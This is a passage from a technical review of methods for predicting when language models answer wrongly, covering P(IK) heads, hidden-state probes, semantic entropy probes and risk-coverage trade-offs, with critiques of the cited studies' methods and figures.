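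A head trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems better than trivia questions. This may be because the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is apparent from the question. The dataset includes both "What is 36 plus 32?" and "What is 7,781 minus 5,071?", and it takes little self-knowledge to guess that a model is more likely to get the second one wrong. On Lambada, the head's ranking was not far above chance. Ranking on unfamiliar tasks generally improved with model size.

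The head was very well calibrated on TriviaQA but mostly underconfident on new tasks. On Lambada it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. One possible reason is that the head had learned to predict failure on unusual trivia questions, and a passage with a missing word is even more unusual, but the paper doesn't test this.

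Training on four tasks largely fixed the problem for those tasks. Calibration also improved on GSM8K, which was not one of them, but the head went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. A developer can't assume that scores on a new task are too low and raise them to compensate. The GSM8K Brier scores also make the head look better than it is, because the model fails most of these problems and even uniformly low predictions would score well.

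### Adding a source or a hint

Kadavath and colleagues trained the head only on bare questions, but its score also rises when the prompt includes helpful text. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when they put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average score, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short article.

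This result alone could mean that the head gives a higher score to any question that comes with background text. Experiments with hints for GSM8K problems are a better check. Kadavath and colleagues cut off worked solutions at various points, and P(IK) generally rose as the model saw more of the solution. Irrelevant hints, taken from other problems, lowered the score. Bad hints, taken from the model's own failed attempts, produced lower scores than good hints, but the scores were still somewhat too high.

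So P(IK) tracks the model's chance of answering correctly given the prompt. But an article that contains the answer, or a correct hint, makes a question easier for any model, so the results would look much the same if the head had learned nothing specific to its own model.

### Does the score reflect the model or the question?

Kadavath and colleagues raised the concern that the P(IK) head might learn how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether this particular model can answer it. To test this, they trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Both models got many of the same TriviaQA questions right and many of the same ones wrong, so the useful cases are the questions that only one model got right.

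| Group of questions | Mean score from model A | Mean score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly by A alone (650) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Answered correctly by B alone (826) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer itself, which is evidence of self-knowledge. If the scores depended only on general difficulty, both models would have given higher scores to the same group of questions. The evidence is limited, though, because the differences are about 6 percentage points and each model's average score is below 0.5 even on the questions it got right.

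Kadavath and colleagues also fine-tuned each of two models, A and B, to predict A's successes and, separately, B's. If a model contains private information about what it knows, it should be the better starting point for predicting its own successes. Starting from B did give better predictions of B's successes, but the choice of starting model made no difference when predicting A's.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the same kind of test on newer models. They fine-tuned each model to predict from an MMLU question alone whether it or another model would answer correctly. A model that is a better predictor in general can predict another model's results better than that model does, which hides any self-knowledge. The last column below gives the gap between self-prediction and prediction by the other model, averaged over the two target models to remove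 most of this effect.

| Models (first; second) | AUROC for the first: by itself, by the other | AUROC for the second: by itself, by the other | Average advantage of self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B (Kadavath and colleagues) | 0.863, 0.863 | 0.872, 0.846 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B; Llama3-70B (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.763, 0.732 | 0.747, 0.753 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B; Llama3.1-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.730, 0.737 | 0.728, 0.703 | 0.009 |
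| Qwen2.5-7B; Qwen3-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.719, 0.751 | 0.756, 0.714 | 0.005 |

All four averages are positive but tiny, and the published figures have no error margins. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. For practical purposes that seems right, because another model of similar strength can predict a model's errors about as well as the model itself can.

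These averages might hide some self-knowledge because different models often succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained linear probes at the last token of the question on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. When two models agree this often, a probe that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. On the full test sets, probes on another model's hidden states predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own, except for one of the three models on factual questions.

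Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models disagreed. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC. It first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and then grew, which fits the idea that it comes from the model recalling (or failing to recall) a particular fact. They found no advantage on mathematics questions.

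The advantage is statistically significant, but these questions are very hard to predict. When the test also included a 32-billion-parameter model as an outside predictor, the probe on Gemma-2-9B's own states beat the best outside probe on TriviaQA by 0.034 AUROC. The percentage reported with that figure implies that Gemma's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.53, so without the signal that models share, its predictions are barely better than guessing.

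### How much the wording gives away

The shared part of the signal could come from simple features of the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several that a predictor can use without any information about the model:

- Some question types are easier to get right by chance. On the trivia dataset Mintaka, Llama-3-8B was right on 73% of yes-or-no questions and 40% of questions with a numerical answer.
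- Models do better in some subjects than in others, so recognizing the subject is already a useful guess.
- Some datasets mark correct answers as wrong. ParaRel, a set of facts written from templates, asks which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that the model "fails" on questions about fields of work.

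To measure the total effect of such shortcuts, Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which can represent the topic and type of a question but holds very little factual knowledge. They trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, without any access to Llama. The classifier reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. They then subtracted its AUROC from that of a probe on Llama's own hidden states, and attributed the difference to self-awareness.

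They also removed some of the shortcuts by testing ParaRel on subjects absent from training and dropping the two-choice questions from HotpotQA.

| Dataset | Probe on Llama's hidden states | Text-only classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no two-choice questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |

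(The paper also gives 0.701 for the text-only classifier on the original HotpotQA, which would lower that difference to 0.104.)

The drop from 0.888 to 0.703 on ParaRel is the most important result here. It shows that most of the probe's apparent success came from identifying subjects Llama does badly in. The probe still beat the text-only classifier in every case, so the hidden states contain information that the text-only classifier missed.

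It is less clear how much of that is self-awareness, because subtracting AUROCs assumes they are additive, and they are not. The difference on ParaRel doubled when the shortcuts were removed, although Llama's knowledge of itself was the same, because improving on 0.826 is harder than improving on 0.576. The difference also depends on how good the text-only classifier is, and a small encoder probably misses some of the information in the wording.

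In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger text encoder from OpenAI. On TriviaQA, their text-only classifier beat a linear probe on the model's own hidden states for five of six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the classifier's AUROC was 0.852 and the probe's was 0.804. But when they applied the TriviaQA-trained predictors to questions about people's birth years and which countries cities are in, the probe did better for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.88, against 0.58 to 0.72 for the classifier.

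The hidden states seem to carry information about likely success that generalizes to new factual topics better than the text-only predictions do. This information could be knowledge about the model itself, or a better representation of how obscure a person or city is. Another language model might share that representation, but Cencerrado and colleagues did not test another model's hidden states. They found that questions a model answered with "I don't know" usually scored even lower than questions it tried to answer and got wrong, so the probe's score is related to whether the model will attempt an answer.

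The obscurity of a question's subject does seem to explain much of the probes' success. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and trained probes on the model's hidden states for that list. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, these probes kept about three-quarters of the original probes' advantage over chance, even though the model was never given the full question. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, they fell to chance, since a term like "savings account" doesn't indicate how many steps a problem needs.

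Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that studies of this kind should compare a probe with predictions made without access to the model's internals, rather than with chance. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA but no text-only predictor, so their result is hard to interpret by that standard.

Output probabilities may be less affected by these shortcuts, because a single number can carry little information about a question's topic. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. This score had an AUROC of 0.692 on the original ParaRel, far below the probe's, but 0.731 on new subjects, slightly above the probe's. They tested only one simple instruction on short factual questions for this result, and the same score did badly on a dataset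 that asks for long explanations.

### Hard for people and hard for the model

"Hard for anyone" can also mean hard for people. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty rating based on students' results. They trained linear probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict either that rating or the model's own success rate. They scored the probes by rank correlation, where 1 means the predicted and actual orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

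The probes' predictions reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' rating but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. A model's hidden states are thus better for predicting what students find hard than what the model will get wrong. Part of the gap may be sampling noise, which no probe can predict, since the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B came from only five samples per problem. But Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 samples for the Qwen models, and the correlation was still only 0.64.

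A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results nevertheless predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did, so the probes had learned more than what people find difficult. The objection could still hold if the probes learned what is hard for language models in general. On mathematics, the results of Ashuach and colleagues fit that explanation well.

Predictions also got worse as the model reasoned for longer. On three mathematics datasets, raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy, based on a majority vote among five answers, from 86.6% to 92.0%, but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible, non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was there but in a form that a linear probe could not use. The drop fits Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that a model usually can't predict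 where its reasoning will lead. It suggests that probing a model before it answers will be less useful for models that reason at length than it was for the 2022 models, which answered trivia questions in a few words.

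## Semantic entropy probes: the original experiments

P(IK) needs training questions with known answers, because its labels record how often the model was right. Kossen and colleagues instead trained a probe to predict how much the model's answers to a question differ in meaning, which can be measured without an answer key. Measuring this requires sampling several answers to each question, but only while preparing the training data. Once trained, the semantic entropy probe (SEP) needs only one pass of the model.

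### Measuring semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked the same question about the drug sotorasib several times sometimes names the correct target, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

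The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. A separate language model classifies entailment, taking each answer together with the question as input because "Paris" on its own doesn't assert anything. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifications against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and found accuracies of 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages.

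Requiring entailment in both directions can split answers that most people would treat as the same. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers into different groups and rated the model as uncertain.

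If $n_k$ of the $N$ sampled answers fall into group $k$, and there are $K$ groups, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}.$$

This is the "discrete" version, which only counts answers. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigns it, so it requires access to those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

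Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and seven answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille. The entropy is then

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Other splits of ten answers give these values:

| Answers in each group | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
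| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 in each of ten groups | 2.30 |

An even split between two meanings has lower entropy than the Paris example, even though each meaning makes up only half the samples. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread, which is related to, but not the same as, the chance that the most common answer is right.

The entropy estimated from ten samples can never exceed 2.30, however many different answers the model could produce. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared estimates from small samples with one from 100 answers and found that ten answers underestimate the entropy on average because they miss rarer meanings. This probably does little harm to a probe that only learns to tell high entropy from low, since the bias should mostly shrink values that are already large.

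The formula printed by Kossen and colleagues divides each count by $K$, the number of groups, when it should divide by $N$, the number of samples. In the Paris example, that would give "shares" of 7/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of −1.34, which is impossible. Farquhar and colleagues divide by $N$, as do McCabe and colleagues. The mistake is apparently only in the text and did not affect the experiments. With the printed formula, ten identical answers would score about −23, so the paper could hardly have measured an average of 0.50 on questions that the model mostly answered correctly. But *ShED-HD* (2025), a later paper on detecting hallucinations on small devices, repeats the mistake, so any code written from these papers is worth checking.

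### How well semantic entropy finds errors

Counting the distinct meanings among a model's sampled answers can detect wrong answers almost as well as semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from a 30-billion-parameter model. The samples had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The count had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

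Farquhar and colleagues compared detection methods on 30 combinations of models and question sets, where answers were about a sentence long. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a correctness probe.

If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it ten times, the semantic entropy of its answers is zero. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such errors from their method's scope. They argue that confabulations must make up a large part of real errors, because semantic entropy beat a correctness probe that could in principle catch other kinds too. This is suggestive, but the probe may have done worse for other reasons, such as having only 400 training questions. SEPs have the same limitation, because they are trained to predict low entropy for a question that gets the same wrong answer ten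 times.

### Training the probe

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues had the model write one greedy answer and saved the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. They then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They trained the probe to predict from the hidden state whether this entropy was high or low.

The line between high and low comes from a least-squares rule. For a candidate threshold $\gamma$, let $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ be the average entropies of the questions below and above it. The chosen threshold is

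$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \sum_{j:\,H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j:\,H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2.$$

It splits the questions into two groups whose entropies are as close as possible to their group's average. Take five questions with entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.80, 2.16 and 2.30. A threshold between 0.80 and 2.16 gives a total squared distance of 0.33, while one between 0.33 and 0.80 gives 1.43. The first total is the smallest of the four possible splits, so the first three questions are labeled "low" and the other two "high".

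The exact rule doesn't seem to matter much. Splitting the questions into two equal groups worked almost as well, and graded labels brought no improvement over hard ones in early tests. For one-sentence answers from Llama-2-70B, Kossen and colleagues also dropped training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy to separate the two classes more clearly. This helped the SEPs slightly but not the correctness probes, whose training data they left unfiltered.

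The last step is to fit a logistic regression. For a hidden state $h$, with learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$, it predicts

$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

The probe's score is the probability that the semantic entropy lies above the threshold found in the training data. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean the answer has a 90% chance of being wrong, and choosing a cut-off for flagging errors still requires some questions with known answers.

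The training sets contained 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for one-sentence answers, which required sampling 20,000 and 10,000 answers respectively. Fitting the regression then needs only an ordinary processor, and using the probe adds almost no computation to running the model. By contrast, computing semantic entropy for every question takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating one answer.

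SEPs can be trained without an answer key, but this is less of an advantage when labelled questions are easy to get. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that correctness probes on one 8-billion-parameter model improved only modestly beyond 128 to 256 labelled examples. Many developers could check that number of trivia answers. The case for SEPs is stronger when checking answers takes an expert, or when nobody has written reference answers for users' questions.

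### Positions and layers

Kossen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters). The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open (real Google searches) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). Llama-2-7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers of about 15 characters, Llama-3-70B gave one-sentence answers of about 100 characters, and Llama-2-70B gave both kinds.

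At the end of short answers, SEPs predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. SEPs at the last token of the question scored slightly lower. The model's hidden state therefore contains information about how much its answers will vary before it generates any of them. Nakkiran and colleagues' account of semantic calibration would predict this for direct answers.

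A probe that reads the model's hidden state before the model answers gives every answer to a question the same score. This is the main disadvantage of reading early, but the experiments could not show it because they judged only one greedy answer per question. Reading at the end of the answer might have a larger advantage in a product that samples answers at a higher temperature.

Probes generally predicted entropy better from later layers when answers were short, but with one-sentence answers they more often did best from the middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly carry information about the next token, which in a full sentence often depends on grammar and wording and has little to do with uncertainty about the answer.

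A SEP can work from one hidden state, but the paper's main results, shown in its bar charts and tables, use hidden states from five adjacent layers, concatenated at the same token position. Each hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so the probe had 20,480 inputs and only 2,000 training examples. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, makes it possible to fit such a probe.

The researchers chose the five layers separately for each type of probe, by average AUROC on familiar data. They do not say whether this was the AUROC for predicting entropy or for detecting wrong answers. If it was for detecting wrong answers, choosing the layers required knowing the correct answers, even though training the SEP did not.

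### Does the probe really read uncertainty?

A probe can predict entropy well by recognizing the type of question. On BioASQ, SEPs for Llama-2-7B had very high AUROCs even in early layers, where the model is unlikely to have worked out much about the answer. Kossen and colleagues traced this to yes-or-no questions, which are common in BioASQ but not in the other sets. Answers to these questions have only two possible meanings, so their entropy can't exceed 0.69, while the entropy for an open question can reach 2.30. A probe that detects a yes-or-no question can therefore often predict low entropy, but this is little help in judging whether the answer is right, because a model can confidently say "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

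A second experiment tested whether SEPs respond when the model's uncertainty changes. TriviaQA includes passages that make the answer easy to find, which Kossen and colleagues normally leave out. When they put the passage before the question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The SEP's scores, which had clustered around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, even though the SEP had been trained without passages.

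This is good evidence that the probe doesn't just recognize question types, since the questions stayed the same. But any long passage might lower the score. The experiment had no control with irrelevant passages, whereas the P(IK) experiments tested irrelevant hints.

The starting accuracy of 26% is also odd. A table in the same paper gives Llama-2-7B an accuracy of 64.8% for short answers on TriviaQA without passages, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. An entropy of 1.84 corresponds to about six equally common meanings, which would be surprising for a model that is right almost two-thirds of the time. The context test probably used a different prompt or a different way of scoring answers. The fall in entropy is still too large to dismiss, but it might have been smaller with the prompt used in the main experiments.

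### Detecting wrong answers

Predicting entropy is useful here only if it helps find errors. Kossen and colleagues compared SEPs with correctness probes trained on the same number of questions. The table gives the SEP's AUROC minus the correctness probe's, in hundredths, with standard errors across the question sets. A positive number means the SEP did better.

| Model and answers | Familiar question sets | New question sets |
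|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, short | +2.8 ± 1.4 | +10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | +2.1 ± 0.8 | +9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | −0.5 ± 2.6 | +7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | +1.3 ± 0.7 | +7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, one sentence | −1.9 ± 7.5 | +2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, one sentence | −2.0 ± 2.1 | +6.2 ± 1.9 |

The two kinds of probe did about equally well on familiar question sets, which is impressive for SEPs because they were trained without correct answers. On new question sets, SEPs did better with every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points, and the gap was particularly large on BioASQ.

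The paper describes the transfer test in two incompatible ways. In the main text, each probe is trained on one question set and tested on the other three, but in the caption of a figure that plots results by layer, the probes are trained on every set except the one used for testing. An appendix confirms the first version for the tables and bar charts, where the result for each test set is averaged over the probes trained on the other sets. The appendix doesn't mention the layer-by-layer plots, so those may have used the second version.

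The table compares the two methods when training data is narrow. A probe trained on one set can easily learn patterns specific to that set, and a developer with four labelled sets would normally train on all of them. A correctness probe trained on varied questions might reduce the SEPs' lead.

SEPs did worse than semantic entropy and P(True) on new question sets. Both of those methods need ten additional answers. The version of P(True) in this comparison includes ten sampled answers in the prompt before asking the model about one of them. The results therefore don't show how SEPs compare with a P(True) score that takes no extra samples.

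Combining the two kinds of probe may also help somewhat. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found only moderate correlations on TriviaQA, from 0.34 to 0.54, between the risk scores from semantic entropy and those from a correctness probe.

### Is uncertainty easier to read than correctness?

Kossen and colleagues suggest that SEPs transfer better because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts and on labels that can be noisy. Uncertainty should then be easier to predict from the model's internal state.

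By definition, the model and the prompt completely determine how likely each answer is, and therefore the true semantic entropy. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world. If a model has learned a falsehood as thoroughly as a fact, its hidden states may look the same in both cases, and no probe could tell them apart.

As direct evidence, Kossen and colleagues point out that SEPs predict entropy with a higher AUROC than correctness probes predict correctness. But the two labels differ in more than whether they are internal or external. The entropy label summarizes ten answers, while the correctness label depends on one greedy answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's results suggest that averaging over ten answers somewhat improves the labels for a correctness probe too. Some of the success in predicting entropy also comes from shortcuts, such as those allowed by the yes-or-no questions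 in BioASQ.

The point about noisy labels has better support. Kossen and colleagues marked short answers as right or wrong by their word overlap with the reference answer. Srey and colleagues compared probes trained on several kinds of automatic labels and found that labels from a language model judge consistently gave a higher AUROC than word-overlap labels. The correctness probes in the original comparison may therefore have been weaker than necessary.

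The results for Llama-2-70B fit this explanation. On new question sets, the SEP led by 7.9 points with short answers and word-overlap labels, but by only 2.2 points with one-sentence answers and GPT-4 labels. Answer length and training set size also changed, so the better labels may not fully explain the smaller lead.

There is strong evidence that the hidden states contain information about correctness, even if the labels were noisy. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, gave 11 models questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, together with either a right or a wrong answer. They then trained probes on the hidden state at the last token, with AUROCs ranging from 0.80 to 0.97. The probes did much better than P(True) and semantic entropy on these questions but only tied with them on standard question sets. Probes trained on stand-ins for entropy failed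 to separate right from wrong answers.

So a correctness probe can pick up information that a measure of uncertainty misses. An important limitation is that the models read answers supplied by the researchers. A model that generated a misconception itself may not represent it as false in the same way.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked directly for signals of uncertainty and error using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features linked to uncertainty by comparing uncertain and confident answers that were all correct, and features linked to errors by comparing wrong and right answers that were all confident. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features were linked only to uncertainty, 255 only to errors and 102 to both.

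The largest difference between the two groups was more than 6 standard deviations for the uncertainty features, but less than 0.8 for the error features. This supports the idea that uncertainty is easier to read than error. The method also explains part of the gap, because the researchers defined uncertainty by the entropy of the model's own output and compared only the most and least certain quarters of the questions. The late layers, where the differences were largest, also directly produce that output.

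The error signal was weaker but still useful. Three of the features linked to both uncertainty and errors were enough to predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79. These experiments measured entropy over the four answer letters of multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether semantic entropy in free-form answers behaves the same way. The features linked only to errors were also unstable. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of those features in Llama stayed in that category.

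Kossen and colleagues offer another explanation, which seems more convincing. A correctness probe may learn patterns that only hold in its training set. For example, it might learn that the model is bad at a certain subject, which doesn't help with questions on other subjects. Seo and colleagues' test on new ParaRel subjects showed how large this effect can be.

If this is the main problem, more varied training data should help, and it does. Cho and colleagues found that correctness probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, which is often close to guessing. Training on several datasets raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes scored about the same on familiar data as in a leave-one-out test, and clear differences appeared only with larger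 changes in the data. If correctness were too external to read from hidden states, changing the mix of training questions should not make this much difference.

The same paper shows that the SEPs' lead did not come from a better choice of layers. It found that middle layers perform best on unfamiliar data and that early and final layers perform worst. Kossen and colleagues mostly used the last layers for SEPs, but they used middle layers for the correctness probes on Mistral 7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B. The SEPs still led by 6 to 11 points on these three models.

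SEPs also learn shortcuts, but theirs may transfer to new data more easily than those of accuracy probes. An SEP could rely on recognizing yes-or-no questions, which limit the number of possible meanings in any dataset, whereas the subjects a model is weak in, which an accuracy probe could learn, differ between datasets. Measuring how much of the SEPs' lead comes from predicting uncertainty itself would require training both kinds of probe on several question sets, with correctness labels from a reliable judge, and testing them on a set that neither had seen.

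## Side-by-side comparisons of single readings and repeated sampling

Semantic entropy requires about ten extra answers per question, while a probe or a token probability requires none. Researchers have to test both kinds of method on the same questions, with the same model and labels, to find out whether the extra answers are worth generating. The results depend on the model, the questions and, to a surprising extent, how a study grades the answers.

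### A correctness probe against semantic entropy

Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy, an SEP, a correctness probe, and the answer's average token log-probability. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B on questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended questions based on medical exams. Both probes read the hidden state at the last token before the answer. The correctness probe predicts the same thing as P(IK), but it is a logistic regression on an unchanged model, whereas Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. The probe is therefore much easier to build but possibly less accurate.

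The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models. Its two combined methods feed two risk scores into another logistic regression.

| Signal | Extra answers | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0 | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| SEP | 0 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0 | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| SEP and correctness probe | 0 | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
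| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy and correctness probe | 10 | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.691 |

Semantic entropy was the best individual signal on all three question sets, but the correctness probe scored only 0.025 to 0.043 lower. The correctness probe beat the SEP on two sets and tied with it on BioASQ. Kossen and colleagues had found the two kinds of probe about equally good on familiar questions, but they labelled short answers by word overlap. Phillips and colleagues labelled answers with a language model, so their result fits the idea that noisy labels had weakened the earlier correctness probes.

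The results vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored higher than the correctness probe for Llama (0.884 vs. 0.813) and Ministral (0.823 vs. 0.750), the same for Gemma (0.752), and lower for Qwen (0.844 vs. 0.888). Phillips and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the model. They may be right, but each figure comes from only 150 test questions and has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.05, so the Qwen result, taken alone, could easily be due to chance.

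A plot of Qwen's scores gives a better reason to take the difference seriously. Many of the model's TriviaQA answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero because all ten samples meant the same thing, so semantic entropy cannot rank them. The correctness probe gave these answers a range of risk scores, which were often higher for the wrong ones.

### Deciding when to answer

This failure matters most in selective prediction, where a system answers only if its risk score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

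Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four of them wrong. Two detectors sort its answers from lowest to highest risk, with R for right and W for wrong:

- Detector A: (R R R R W) W R R W W, where the five answers in brackets all have a score of zero
- Detector B: R R R W W R R W R W

Counting ties as half, detector A has an AUROC of 0.75 and detector B has 0.71.

| Answers given | Wrong answers, detector A | Wrong answers, detector B |
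|---|---|---|
| 3 | not possible because of the tie | 0 (0%) |
| 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| 8 | 2 (25%) | 3 (38%) |
| 10 | 4 (40%) | 4 (40%) |

If users will accept at most one error in ten answers, they can't use detector A, because one in five answers is wrong even in its safest group. With detector B, they can get three answers without an error. Detector A still has the higher AUROC because AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and most of those pairs don't include any of the few safest answers.

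A threshold also has to meet its target error rate on new questions. For each target, Phillips and colleagues chose the loosest threshold that met it on one set of 150 questions, then measured the actual error rate on another set. The target calibration error is the average gap between the target and actual rates. For example, if targets of 10%, 20% and 30% lead to actual error rates of 18%, 22% and 31%, the gaps are 8, 2 and 1 points, and the target calibration error is 3.7 points, or 0.037. The study averaged over targets from 5% to 30%.

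If a method abstains from every question, it has no error rate of its own, so the study calculates its target calibration error from the model's overall error rate. On MedicalQA, where Gemma is wrong 83% of the time, six of the seven methods had the same target calibration error of 0.657, which is about what a system that never answers would get. A bad score can therefore mean that the system made many more errors than its target allowed, or that it safely refused to answer anything.

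Ministral's results on BioASQ show the same kind of floor as detector A. Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of all the methods (0.811), but no entropy-based method could get the error rate below 15% without abstaining on nearly every question. Adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC to 0.791, but improved the risk-coverage curve and reduced the target calibration error from 0.071 to 0.061.

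Adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only five of the 12 pairs of model and question set, including all three for Qwen. It also reduced the target calibration error in only five pairs, and for Qwen on BioASQ the error nearly doubled, from 0.197 to 0.389. The paper's claim that the combined score generally improves on entropy alone is true of the entropy-based signals that need less compute, but not of semantic entropy.

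One likely reason is that the combining regression was trained on the same questions as the correctness probe. A probe looks more accurate on its own training questions than on new ones, so the regression probably relied on it too much. Phillips and colleagues mention this bias but consider it mild. Training the regression on separate questions would be an easy fix.

The more useful result may be the combination of the two probes, which requires no extra answers. The combination beat the SEP alone in nine of the 12 pairs, and its average AUROC on TriviaQA practically equalled that of semantic entropy. On the two medical sets, it was 0.03 to 0.04 below semantic entropy.

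### Confidence in the first token

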